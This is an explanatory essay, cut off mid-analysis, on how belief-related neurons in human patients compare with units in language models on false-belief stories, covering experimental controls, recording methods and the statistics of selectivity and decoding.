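# Parallels between belief representations in language models and the human brain's theory-of-mind systems

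## The false-belief task and the two kinds of recording

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and to predict behaviour from them. Psychologists began studying how children develop it in the early 1980s, and neuroscientists later found cells and regions in the human brain whose activity changes when a person works out what someone else believes. In 2023, members of a group that had recorded such cells gave large language models nearly the same stories they had used in the recordings. These models produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and they can now answer many questions about a character's beliefs.

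Researchers have tested in three ways whether language models and human brains represent other people's beliefs similarly. They have compared single units in a model with single neurons on the same task, tested models with the story contrasts (localizers) that brain-imaging researchers use to find belief-related regions, and tried to predict brain activity from a model's internal activity.

A model and a person can be alike in the answers they give or in how they reach them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate the difference with multiplication. A model with a big enough lookup table would get the same products as a person without using the same procedure. Shared mechanism means the same procedure, and right answers alone cannot establish it, which is the main reason for examining what happens inside the model and the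 brain.

### The jar story and its controls

You and Tom see a jar on a table. Tom leaves the room, and while he is gone you move the jar to the cupboard. Where does Tom think the jar is?

In a false-belief task, a story in which a character misses a change is followed by a question about what the character believes. In one version, a character misses a jar being moved from a table, so he believes it is still there. This version comes from *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (2021), in which Jamali, Grannan and colleagues played it to surgical patients while recording from single neurons.

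As the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1978, if Tom's belief were true, anyone could answer correctly by naming the jar's real position, without considering what Tom believes. The belief therefore has to be false. Young children answer by naming the real position. Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, acted out a puppet version in which Big Bird hides the cookies while Cookie Monster watches television, then asked children where Cookie Monster thinks they are. Children a little over three were right 20% of the time, children of about four were right 80% of the time, and children nearing five were always right. Children who answered wrongly always gave the cookies' real location.

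When researchers test adults, they are less interested in the answer than in what the brain does to reach it. Much of the brain's activity during the jar story is unrelated to Tom's belief, such as processing speech and keeping track of the table and the cupboard. To isolate the activity related to the belief, researchers compare the story with others that differ from it as little as possible.

In the true-belief version, Tom leaves, and you open the jar but don't move it. The question and the right answer stay the same. Both stories require thinking about Tom's belief, so a difference in brain activity between them should reflect whether the belief is true. But it might also reflect the fact that the jar moves in only one of them. Jamali and colleagues therefore added a version in which Tom leaves but watches through the window as you move the jar. A neuron that responds only to the movement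 should respond to this version as it does to the false-belief story, whereas a neuron that tracks whether Tom's belief is true should respond as it does to the true-belief story.

The false-photograph control removes the belief from the story. Someone photographs the jar on the table and then moves the jar to the cupboard, and the listener is asked where the jar is in the picture. The answer is again the table, and the listener again has to keep the past state separate from the present one, but the question is about a picture, not a mind. Activity that is stronger for the belief story than for the photograph story is therefore a candidate for something specific to thinking about minds. A "true" photograph story, in which the jar stays put after the picture is taken, is used to identify neurons that respond to any mismatch between past and present.

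Zaitchik-Samet devised the photograph task for children and found it no easier for them than the belief task. This makes it an attractive control, because a difference in brain activity is less likely to come from one story being harder. Imaging researchers adopted it widely. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 false-belief imaging studies, 15 of which used the photograph task.

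The two tasks are not a perfect match, though. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave both to the same 66 three- and four-year-olds. Thirty-seven passed the belief task and 33 the photograph task, but only 21 passed both, close to the 18 or 19 expected if the two abilities were unrelated. Perner and colleagues think the tasks are hard for different reasons. The photograph is a correct record of an earlier moment, while Tom's belief is a wrong one about where the jar is now. A child who fails the photograph task may simply be unsure whether the question is about the picture or the room. In a version with drawings, getting children to look at the back of the picture raised correct answers from 53% to 94%.

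So a stronger response to belief stories than to photograph stories could be a response to belief specifically, or to misrepresentation of any kind. A few imaging studies have tried to separate these with false-sign stories. In an example from Schurz and colleagues, children have turned a signpost to a monastery towards a golf course. The sign is wrong about the present, and no mind is involved.

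Jamali and colleagues also checked whether people could answer the questions without the story, for example because the wording of "Where does Tom think the jar is?" hinted at "table". They gave 14 healthy volunteers only the questions, each with two possible answers. The volunteers chose correctly 52% of the time, which is about chance.

### Spikes and voxels

Neurons, or nerve cells, signal to each other with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Recording spikes in a person requires putting an electrode into the brain, and in practice researchers do this only in patients who need surgery for medical reasons. Jamali and colleagues worked with patients who were awake while surgeons placed a deep brain stimulator. They advanced five fine tungsten electrodes in steps of 10 to 100 micrometres until spikes appeared, held them still for a few minutes to check that the signal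 was stable, and then started the stories.

An electrode picks up spikes from every neuron near its tip. Spikes from one neuron have much the same shape each time, so software groups them by shape. A neuron also needs a moment to recover after a spike, so Jamali and colleagues rejected any group in which more than 1% of the intervals between spikes were shorter than two milliseconds, since it probably included more than one cell. This left them with about 12 neurons per session.

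In each trial, the researchers counted each neuron's spikes in a one-second window that began 0.2 seconds into the question. The neurons fired slowly, at about 1.6 spikes per second. If spikes came at random at that rate, about a fifth of these windows would contain none. A single trial therefore provides very little information about a neuron, so the task has to be repeated with many stories.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it measures blood oxygen rather than spikes. When neurons in a spot become more active, the extra blood flowing there brings more oxygen than they use, and the scanner detects the surplus. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the typical change at 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline signal. It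 peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to die away. The question about Tom lasts about two seconds, so the blood response peaks after the question ends. Breathing, heartbeat and small head movements also change the signal, and analysts have to remove these effects.

The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one reading for each. A voxel can represent a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* This pooling matters a good deal for the comparison with models because it can hide differences between neurons. If half the neurons in a voxel fired more when Tom was wrong and the other half fired more when he was right, the voxel's reading would hardly change between the two stories, even though every neuron distinguished them. Such a mix is plausible. Ziv Williams,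 the senior researcher on the single-neuron recordings, says in the McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021) that neurons even within a small area do very different things, and that not all of them take part in social reasoning.

Koc and colleagues report that the blood signal tracks local field potentials more closely than spiking. These potentials are slow voltage changes that mostly reflect the input a region receives and processes. The paper also reports that spiking can drop without any change in the blood signal. Measurements from a voxel and a neuron in the same place can therefore differ and both be accurate.

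### Tokens, layers and units

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Where does Tom think the jar is?" is about eight tokens. The model assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so information from the story, such as the fact that Tom had left, can reach the word "think" in the question. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

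The vector a layer outputs is called its activation vector, and each number in it is a unit. The 300th number in layer 20's output is the same unit for any text, with a new value at every token. A model with 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per vector would have 200,000 units.

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, treated a unit's value as the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. They ran each story and its question through a model, kept only the vectors for the question's tokens, and averaged each unit over those tokens, which gave one number per unit for each story. The false-belief and true-belief stories in a pair share the same question, so any difference in the averages must have come from the story. But it might not have come from Tom's belief, because the word "cupboard" occurs in only one of the two jar stories and a unit's value might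 reflect that word.

A unit corresponds only loosely to a neuron. It is a position in a list rather than a physical cell, and its value can be negative, unlike a firing rate. Many papers call units "artificial neurons" or "embeddings", but here "neuron" always means the biological cell.

### Selectivity and decoding

A neuron or unit is selective if its activity differs reliably between two kinds of trial. Take a unit with the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 for four false-belief stories and 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for four true-belief stories. To judge whether such a gap could be luck, Jamali, Williams and Cai used the Mann–Whitney U test, which looks only at the order of the values. Rank all eight from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the false-belief group: 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ trials in the two groups and *R*₁ as the rank sum of the first,

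*U*₁ = *n*₁*n*₂ + *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1)/2 − *R*₁ = 16 + 10 − 26 = 0.

A value of zero means the two groups are completely separated. There are 70 ways to split eight ranks into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the groups completely (one in each direction), so the probability of this happening by chance is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But about one in twenty units with no preference would also pass that threshold. If none of a model's 200,000 units had a preference, about 10,000 would still appear selective, so a count of selective units means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance.

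For voxels, the calculation is a regression, *Y* = *Xβ* + *ε*. *Y* is one voxel's signal over the whole scan, *X* holds the expected blood response to each type of story, *β* holds the weights that best fit the signal, and *ε* is the remainder. If the weight for belief stories reliably exceeds the weight for photograph stories, the voxel is selective for belief stories. Subtracting one weight from the other assumes that adding a belief to the story leaves the rest of the brain's activity unchanged. Logothetis considers this assumption untenable all too often in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*.

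Decoding turns the question round. Instead of asking whether activity differs between known kinds of trial, one trains a simple classifier to tell from the activity which kind of trial took place, and then tests it on trials that played no part in the training. Its strength is that it can combine many elements. Suppose two units have these values:

- false-belief stories: (5, 4), (2, 1), (8, 7)
- true-belief stories: (4, 5), (1, 2), (7, 8)

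Neither unit alone can reliably distinguish the two kinds of story, because its values for them overlap almost entirely. But the first unit's value minus the second's is +1 for every false-belief story and −1 for every true-belief story. A classifier that has learned this rule will label a new story with the values (3, 2) as false-belief. Decoding accuracy is the share of new trials the classifier labels correctly, and chance is 50% when the two kinds of trial are equally common.

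The classifiers have to be tested on new trials because, when there are more units than stories, as in any language model, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training stories perfectly, even if the labels are random. For the neurons, Jamali and colleagues trained on 80% of trials and tested on the other 20%, repeated this 200 times with different splits, and ran the same procedure on shuffled labels to estimate chance accuracy. The model study used a 75/25 split and kept both stories of a pair on the same side, so that no test story had a nearly identical partner in the training set.

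High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the brain or the model uses it to answer. Logothetis adds that a classifier can distinguish two voxel patterns even if they don't come from two separate populations of neurons. Testing whether the information is used requires interfering with the system, and this is where brains and models differ most. Researchers can ablate a model's units, usually by setting them to zero, and run the same story again. An intact model produces the same activations every time it processes the same text, so any change is due to the ablation.

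| | Brain: single neurons | Brain: voxels | Language model: units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements sampled | About 12 per session, of some ten billion in the cortex | Tens of thousands, each pooling a million or so cells | All of them, often hundreds of thousands |
| Noise | High: one or two spikes per trial | High: a signal change under 1%, mixed with breathing, pulse and movement | Practically none for a repeated text |
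| Time | Milliseconds | Seconds, with a peak after 4–6 | No clock time: one value per token at each layer |
| Can researchers read every element? | No | Every voxel, but not the cells in it | Yes |
| Can they disable chosen elements? | Not with recording electrodes | Not with a scanner | Yes |

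## Human neurons that respond to other people's beliefs

Jamali and colleagues studied 15 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who needed stimulators implanted deep in the brain. Eleven did the main task, of whom seven had essential tremor, three had Parkinson's disease and one had dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions. The other four heard a second set of stories. On the way to the deeper target, the surgeons could stop the electrodes in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), the upper inner part of the frontal lobe. Imaging studies had already found more activity there when people think about what others believe.

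The researchers included every neuron with a stable signal, 212 in the main task and 112 in the second, rather than selecting neurons that responded to the stories. The percentages they report are therefore shares of all the neurons they recorded stably.

Each patient heard roughly 144 combinations of story and question. A recorded voice told the story in seven or eight seconds, then asked the question. The same story could come with different questions, so patients could not tell in advance which answer they would need. For example, after hearing that the jar had moved while Tom was out, a patient might have to say where Tom thinks it is or where it really is. Patients answered about 80% of the questions correctly. They did about equally well on beliefs and photographs, and on false and true beliefs, so a neuron that fires more when a question is hard would not be mistaken for a belief neuron.

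### How many neurons, and how many by luck

Forty-two of the 212 neurons (20%) fired differently when the question was about a character's belief than when it was about a photograph or other physical record. A classifier using these 42 neurons correctly labelled 83% of new trials. Forty-nine neurons (23%) fired differently for false and true beliefs, and a classifier using those 49 was right 78% of the time.

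The threshold was a probability of 0.025, so about 0.025 × 212 ≈ 5 neurons would have passed each test by chance even if none had any preference. That number would vary between experiments with a standard deviation of √(212 × 0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 2.3, so both 42 and 49 are far above the range expected by chance. The formula treats the neurons as independent, and neurons from the same patient in the same session are not quite independent, but the gap is too big for this to matter much. Still, about five of the 49, or a tenth, may have passed by chance.

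The 49 neurons that distinguished false-belief from true-belief stories are better evidence than the 42 that distinguished questions about beliefs from questions about pictures, even though the 49 had lower accuracy. The researchers measured firing during the question, and "Where does Tom think the jar is?" has different words from "Where is the jar in the picture?", so the 42 could include neurons that respond to a person's name or to the word "think". The wording can't explain the 49, because false-belief and true-belief stories share the same question.

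The accuracies are probably slightly too high, because they come from combining neurons recorded in different people. For example, Jamali and colleagues took each neuron's response to a randomly chosen false-belief trial and combined the responses as if 49 neurons in one person had produced them at the same moment. They regard the result as a lower bound, because it ignores any information in how neurons fire together. But neurons in one brain also share noise, which can make their combined activity harder to decode, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower.

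The choice of neurons could also have raised the classifier's accuracy. The classifier used only neurons that had passed the test on the same recordings, so any that passed by luck would look informative again. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 50% and 78%, but it is a reason not to compare these percentages too closely with those from other studies.

### Outdated photographs and a window

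To check whether the neurons respond to any mismatch between past and present, Jamali and colleagues tested the classifiers they had trained on false and true beliefs on stories about photographs, some outdated and some still accurate. The classifiers scored 50%, which is chance. Only 11 of the 49 neurons distinguished the two kinds of photograph story.

Of the 49 neurons that distinguished false from true beliefs, 11 also distinguished outdated from accurate photographs. Across the whole sample of 212 neurons, 46 distinguished the photographs, so if the two properties were scattered at random, 49 × 46 / 212 ≈ 10.6 neurons would have both. A neuron that distinguished beliefs was therefore about as likely as the others to distinguish photographs. Most of the 49 did respond to beliefs and not to photographs, but nothing suggests that this part of the cortex is reserved for beliefs. Jamali and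 colleagues acknowledge that many of the neurons carried non-social information, and suggest this could be why some damage to the dmPFC causes problems beyond social reasoning.

Classifiers distinguished the window story, in which Tom sees the jar being moved, from the ordinary false-belief story with 77% accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same for the standard comparison (78%), so the neurons can't have been responding only to the movement.

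Across individual neurons, accuracy on the standard stories had a correlation of only 0.3 with accuracy on the window stories. Noise would weaken the correlation in any case, since window stories made up just a fifth of the belief trials. Still, the evidence that the same neurons respond to beliefs in both kinds of story is weaker than it appears from the two group figures.

Together, these two controls make the result hard to explain away, but the neurons could still be responding to misrepresentation of any kind. Testing that would require something like the false-sign stories.

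### One's own beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

People can't hold a belief they know to be false, so the four additional patients were asked to imagine having one. In one story, they leave the kitchen and a jar then falls from the table to the floor. They were asked where they would expect to find it. Of the 112 neurons in this group, 30 distinguished other people's false beliefs from their true ones, and 31 did so for the patient's own imagined beliefs. When the researchers used the 30 neurons that tracked other people's beliefs to classify the stories about the patient's own, accuracy fell to 49%.

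The overlap again comes out close to what random scattering would give.

| Second distinction | Neurons recorded | Distinguished others' false and true beliefs | Made the second distinction | Did both | Expected to do both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or accurate photograph | 212 | 49 | 46 | 11 | 10.6 |
| One's own imagined false or true belief | 112 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 8.3 |

Electrodes that measure the combined activity of many cells may miss this separation of self and other. In a review of the field, Davis, Kana and Szaflarski (2025), in *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, describe an experiment with such electrodes in which 16 epilepsy patients judged sentences such as "I am honest" and "My neighbor is honest". Exactly the same sites in the dmPFC responded to both, and equally strongly, although the response to the neighbour lasted longer. This is compatible with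 the recordings by Jamali and colleagues, in which "self" and "other" neurons seem to lie side by side. If they do, an electrode that measures many cells at once would respond to both kinds of sentence. The tasks also differ, since deciding whether a neighbour is honest is quite different from working out where he thinks a jar is.

The same four patients also heard stories about second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's belief. For example, Mary moves the jar while Tom is out of the kitchen, and the question is where Mary thinks Tom will look when he comes back. Thirty-two neurons distinguished false from true beliefs roughly as well in these stories as in the simpler, first-order ones, and their average firing rates were nearly identical (1.49 and 1.47 spikes per second). Jamali and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons don't simply respond to how much reasoning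 a story requires.

However, the example can be answered without the extra reasoning. Mary knows that Tom missed the move, so the answer is "the table" whether a patient works out what Mary thinks Tom believes or only what Tom believes. If many of the stories were like this, patients may have skipped the extra reasoning.

### From "false" to "on the table"

Answering the question requires knowing what Tom believes, not just that he is wrong. Some stories were about where an item was, and others were about what it was. In one of the second kind, you replace the jar on the table with an apple while Tom is away, and the question is what Tom believes is on the table. Of the 49 neurons, 60% distinguished false from true beliefs about what an item was, and 34% did so for beliefs about where it was.

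Jamali and colleagues also sorted the items in the characters' beliefs into six categories: common objects, containers, foods, places, animals, and appearances such as "red". A classifier trained to distinguish one category from all the others was right 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. They then calculated how often four things could all be decoded correctly from the neurons' activity on the same trial: whether the question was about a belief, whether the belief was false, whether it concerned a location or an identity, and which category the item was in. The result was 36%, against 0.5⁴ = 6.25% by chance. Four independent distinctions, each 77 or 78% accurate, would give about the same result.

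This is well above chance, but "the contents of another's beliefs" overstates what was decoded. The classifier only had to distinguish common objects from everything else, not a table from a chair. The item Tom has in mind is also in the same category as the word the patient is about to say, so a neuron that responds to the meaning of "table" as the patient prepares to answer would have raised the score just as well as one that represents Tom's belief.

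The link with the patients' answers is more persuasive. The neurons distinguished false from true beliefs with 72% accuracy on trials that patients answered correctly, but only 56% on trials they got wrong. Accuracy for all four pieces of information together fell from 37% to 13%. Average firing rates were about the same on right and wrong trials, so the neurons hadn't simply fired less because the patient was drowsy or distracted. If the neurons had responded only to the words of the story, their accuracy should have been similar whether or not the patient went on to answer correctly.

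This doesn't establish that the neurons produce the answer. Suppose a patient misses that Tom has left the room. She will have understood the story as a true-belief story, and will probably answer the question wrong. Activity that reflects her understanding then won't match the official label the classifier is scored against, wherever in the brain the reasoning takes place.

### Limits of recording in patients

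The study had only fifteen participants, all with a neurological disorder, and some had Parkinson's disease, which can affect social reasoning. The researchers excluded candidates with unusual scores on standard cognitive tests, found no difference in performance between patients with Parkinson's disease and those with essential tremor, and got similar decoding accuracy whichever patient they left out. These checks make it unlikely that a single unusual patient produced the result. But only three patients in the main task had Parkinson's, so the checks can't rule out smaller effects of the disease.

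The electrodes also sampled very little of the brain. The study gives a single set of coordinates for its recordings, six millimetres from the midline. Uta Frith, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the study, called the work "pretty amazing" but wanted to know where the cells get their input (Askham, 2021, *Single neurons may power key 'theory of mind' skills*).

In the experiment with trait judgements, activity reached the visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds, regions around the temporoparietal junction (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet) after about 300, and the medial frontal cortex after about 460. The dmPFC may therefore receive at least part of its information about other people from regions further back in the brain. This order does not prove that one region passes information to the next, and the sentences in that experiment had nothing to do with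 false beliefs. But the neurons Jamali and colleagues found could plausibly carry the result of a computation that other regions have already done.

Surgeons have also tested directly whether some regions are necessary for theory of mind. Davis and colleagues describe two studies from awake operations on tumours in the right hemisphere, in which surgeons briefly applied a current to one spot after another while patients tried to identify mental states from photographs of people's eyes. In the larger study, with 27 patients, stimulating certain frontal sites or the temporoparietal junction caused mistakes on this task but did not disrupt language or spatial abilities. This is causal evidence that these regions contribute to theory of mind in a broad sense, but the critical sites were not in the dmPFC and the task involved no false beliefs. The current also disturbs everything near the electrode,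 so this method can't test the 49 neurons separately from those around them.

No other group appears to have repeated the false-belief recordings. Davis and colleagues found so few intracranial studies of social cognition that they could include every one published since 2010, and the theory-of-mind experiments they describe used trait judgements and pictures of eyes. Members of the original team have since published *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (Cai, Kfir and colleagues, 2026), which is about language rather than beliefs. All that is known about how single human neurons respond to false beliefs still comes from those 15 patients, as do the neural data in the 2023 comparison with language models.

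### The hippocampus and its neighbours

Most other single-neuron recordings in people come from patients with epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and patients can do experiments during their hospital stay. The electrodes often go into the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for remembering events, and the amygdala next to it, which has a large role in emotion. Both could plausibly contribute to understanding a story about Tom. But there seems to be no published recording of hippocampal neurons during a false-belief task, so recordings from the hippocampus during other tasks provide only indirect evidence about false beliefs.

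*Domain-specific representation of social inference by neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study in subject. The team recorded 726 neurons in 14 patients: 236 in the amygdala, 158 in the hippocampus and 332 in two parts of the medial frontal cortex. Patients looked at photographs of faces and hands and answered yes-or-no questions about *why* a person was doing something ("Is the person admiring someone?") or *how* ("Is the person looking to their side?"). They answered both kinds of question about the same photographs, so the pictures could not explain a difference in firing.

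In the amygdala and hippocampus, 49 of 370 sufficiently active neurons (13%) responded differently to why and how questions, 21 of them in the hippocampus. In the medial frontal cortex, 56 of 313 neurons (18%) did. Classifiers using all the recorded neurons distinguished the two question types with 74% accuracy in the amygdala and hippocampus and 86% in the medial frontal cortex. The why questions were somewhat harder, with 87% answered correctly compared with 92% of the how questions, but the results were similar when the researchers accounted for response times.

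Earlier imaging studies with this task found no difference in amygdala or hippocampus activity between why and how questions. Cao and colleagues point out that scanners get a poor signal from such deep structures. Another possible reason is that neurons with opposite responses would largely cancel each other out within a voxel. Of the 105 selective neurons in their study, 60 fired more for why questions and 45 for how questions, in similar proportions across the regions.

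The paper's title includes "domain-specific" because, in the amygdala and hippocampus, mostly different neurons distinguished why from how for faces and for hands, and the distinction did not carry over from one kind of picture to the other. In the medial frontal cortex, it did carry over between faces and hands, but not to photographs of natural scenes, which eight of the patients also saw. Cao and colleagues conclude that the amygdala and hippocampus do not perform an abstract social-inference computation, at least at this level of processing.

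The questions came in blocks, with patients seeing one question and then eight pictures to answer it about. The neurons already distinguished why blocks from how blocks in the gaps before a picture appeared, when there was nobody to make an inference about. Part of the signal must therefore reflect which question the patient had in mind, not an inference about a person. The task also doesn't test false beliefs. It asks about mental states or motives, such as admiring or helping someone, and the patient never has to set aside what is true in order to answer. The study doesn't repeat the dmPFC result either, since its frontal electrodes were in other parts of the medial wall.

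### Abstract codes and separate codes

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) focuses on whether a code carries over to new material, using a task in which patients had to infer something hidden but not social. Courellis (2025), the first author's doctoral thesis, contains a full account. Seventeen patients learned by trial and error which of two buttons to press for each of four pictures. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct buttons switched without warning. Nothing on the screen showed which of the two sets of rules, or contexts, was in force, but a patient who had worked out that the buttons switched together needed only one mistake to know that the other three pictures had switched too.

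The researchers call a neural code for context abstract if a classifier trained on some pictures can identify the context from the response to others. Suppose two neurons have these firing rates:

- picture A: (2, 1) in context 1 and (6, 1) in context 2
- picture B: (2, 5) in context 1 and (6, 5) in context 2

A classifier trained only on picture A will learn that a high rate in the first neuron means context 2, and this rule also works for picture B. If we swap the two values for picture B, it gives (6, 5) in context 1 and (2, 5) in context 2. The contexts are still as easy to distinguish for either picture alone, but the rule from picture A is now always wrong for picture B.

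Courellis analysed 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus. In sessions where patients made the inference, the hippocampal neurons carried an abstract code for context. In sessions where they did not, context could not be decoded from these neurons above chance. The code also disappeared on trials that patients got wrong. No other region showed this change. *The shape of our thoughts*, a post about the study by members of the team, notes that the restriction to the hippocampus differs from earlier results in monkeys. Explaining the rules to patients had much the same effect as letting them discover the rules. Five patients who had not made the inference in their first session heard a spoken explanation during a break of about four minutes. They made the inference in the second session, and the code appeared in their hippocampal neurons.

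In a control analysis, Courellis removed every neuron that distinguished the contexts on its own, and the remaining neurons still carried an abstract code for context. A count of selective cells, such as 49 of 212, therefore doesn't show how many neurons take part.

A comparable test for Tom would be to train a classifier on stories about where something is and test it on stories about what something is. For the dmPFC recordings, accuracy was measured separately for the two kinds of story, at 84% and 81%, so these results don't show whether one classifier would work for both.

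A brain could keep track of a combination such as "on the table, according to Tom" with neurons that respond only to that combination, or with some neurons for the table and others for Tom's point of view that are active together. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, studied this for combinations of pictures and questions. Their 16 patients saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then two pictures in turn, and chose the picture that best fitted the question.

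Of 3,109 neurons in the hippocampus and nearby regions, 597 fired differently depending on the picture. That number is high partly because the researchers had chosen pictures they already knew would activate some neurons. More surprisingly, 200 neurons fired differently depending on the question, even while the patient was looking at a picture, when about three would have done so by chance. In the hippocampus, 107 of 1,136 neurons did so. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. A classifier trained to identify the question from responses to some pictures was right 76% of the time on other pictures, against 20% by chance, so the neurons encoded the question largely independently of what the patient was looking at.

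Bausch and colleagues describe the picture neurons and the question neurons as largely separate populations, and most of these neurons did belong to only one group. However, 73 neurons belonged to both, more than the roughly 38 expected by chance (597 × 200 / 3,109).

The researchers also found a possible way for the two populations to work together. When a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, fired, question neurons in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment and persisted after it. The researchers analyzed six sessions from four patients, and the pattern was significant in three sessions from two of those patients. The University of Bonn (2026), where the team works, says an important next step is to test whether disrupting this interaction stops people from retrieving the right memory or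 making the right decision.

A story may not engage such context neurons at all. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two different stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala that responded to the person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories during learning, and all of them did during recall. The researchers could decode who or what a story was about, but not which story it was. This may differ from the Bonn result because the questions in Bonn changed what patients had to do with a picture, whereas a second story about the same person changes only the surroundings. Tom's absence from the room falls somewhere in between, because it is a detail of a story but the answer depends on it.

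Hippocampal neurons seem to track who a text is about. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (Science, 2024) reports that neurons selective for a particular noun became active again when patients read a pronoun that referred to it. Jamali and colleagues sometimes replaced "Tom" with "he" in their questions. A hippocampal neuron that responds to "Tom" might well fire at that "he" too. This would help identify whose belief the question is about, but not what he believes.

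## Testing model units with the same stories

The comparison between belief-related neurons and model units began in July 2023, when Jamali, Williams and Cai downloaded sixteen language models and gave them stories adapted from those the patients had heard during the neuron recordings. The largest model, Falcon-40b, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the smallest were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The rest came from the LLaMA and Pythia families and from smaller versions of Falcon. These models are long out of date, and current ones answer questions about such stories far better, but repeating the study with current models would raise most of the same difficulties in interpreting the results.

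### Sixteen models and 76 stories

The 76 stories formed 38 pairs, each with a false-belief and a true-belief version of the same length. In one pair, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter. Before he comes back, the wallet falls on the floor in the false-belief version, while nobody touches it in the true-belief version.

A model asked where Charles will look might produce a long paragraph without a clear answer. To measure accuracy, the researchers therefore ended each story with an unfinished sentence, "Charles will look for the wallet on the", and compared the probabilities the model gave to "counter" and "floor". The more probable word counted as its answer.

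On average, the models correctly answered 70% of questions about the facts, 68% of those about true beliefs and 52% of those about false beliefs. The lowest false-belief score was 26%, about what one would expect from a model that usually names the real location, as young children do. The highest was 69%, or about 26 of 38 stories, from a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. A guesser would score at least that high 1.7% of the time, and the best of sixteen independent guessers would do so about a quarter of the time. As a group, the six models with at least 12 billion parameters did reliably better on false beliefs than the ten smaller ones (*p* = 0.01), so they were probably not all guessing, but none of them was good at the task.

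The true-belief score is also weaker evidence of belief tracking than it looks, because the true-belief wallet story never mentions the floor, so a model can get it right by repeating the only location in the text. This shortcut can raise scores a great deal. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. The model was right 94% of the time when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

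To measure the units, Jamali, Williams and Cai reused the patients' wording, "Where will Charles look for his wallet?" They applied the Mann–Whitney test to each unit's average values for the 38 false-belief and 38 true-belief stories. The test ranks the values, calculates *U*₁ from the false-belief ranks and *U*₂ from the true-belief ranks, and uses the smaller as *U*. Among the 38 × 38 = 1,444 possible pairs of one false-belief and one true-belief story, *U*₁ counts those in which the true-belief story has the higher value, and *U*₂ counts those in which the false-belief story does. If a unit's values don't tend to be higher for either kind of story, *U*₁ and *U*₂ should each be near 722, with a standard deviation of about 96. A unit passes the 0.05 threshold if *U* is below about 533, which means that one kind of story has the higher value in at least 63% of the pairs.

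### How many units pass by chance

Selective units were most common in Falcon-40b's 25th layer, at 6.3%. LLaMA-30b peaked at 5.6% in its 19th layer. The share in each model's best layer averaged 3.9% for the large models and 0.6% for the small ones.

The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.05 and report no correction for the number of tests. At that threshold, 50 in every 1,000 units would pass a calibrated test by chance. In Falcon-40b's best layer, 63 in every 1,000 passed. The large models averaged 39, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. These figures come from each model's best layer, and the best of several dozen layers should exceed 50 by chance.

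The small models' figure casts doubt on this seemingly fatal objection. If chance produced 50 in every 1,000, their best layers should have had more than six. The test must be stricter than its label suggests, probably because it ignores the pairing of the stories.

A unit's value might depend heavily on the topic but always be 0.1 higher for the false-belief version. For example, it might be 5.1 and 5.0 for the wallet stories, and 2.1 and 2.0 for a pair about an apple. All 38 differences would then point the same way, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred billion tries. However, the Mann–Whitney test compares every false-belief story with every true-belief story, whatever its topic. The false-belief value is higher in only 741 of the 1,444 combinations, or 51%, so the unit fails the test by a wide margin.

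The general rule comes from the variance of a difference between two measurements *X* and *Y* with correlation *ρ*:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = *σ*²_X + *σ*²_Y − 2*ρσ*_X*σ*_Y

An unpaired test leaves out the last term. OnlineStatBook's *Difference Between Means, Correlated Pairs* gives an example with variances of 128 and 152 and a correlation of 0.8. The differences have a variance of 57, but an unpaired test would use 280. The same issue arises in genetics when researchers compare a tumour with healthy tissue from the same patient. *A robust tool for discriminative analysis and feature selection in paired samples* notes that pairing leaves the average difference unchanged but can greatly change its statistical significance.

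If the two variances are equal, the real standard error is √(1 − *ρ*) times the one an unpaired test assumes. For a test that works with averages, a nominal 5% threshold then passes this share of units with no preference:

- 5% if *ρ* = 0
- 2.8% if *ρ* = 0.2
- 0.6% if *ρ* = 0.5
- less than one in a billion if *ρ* = 0.9

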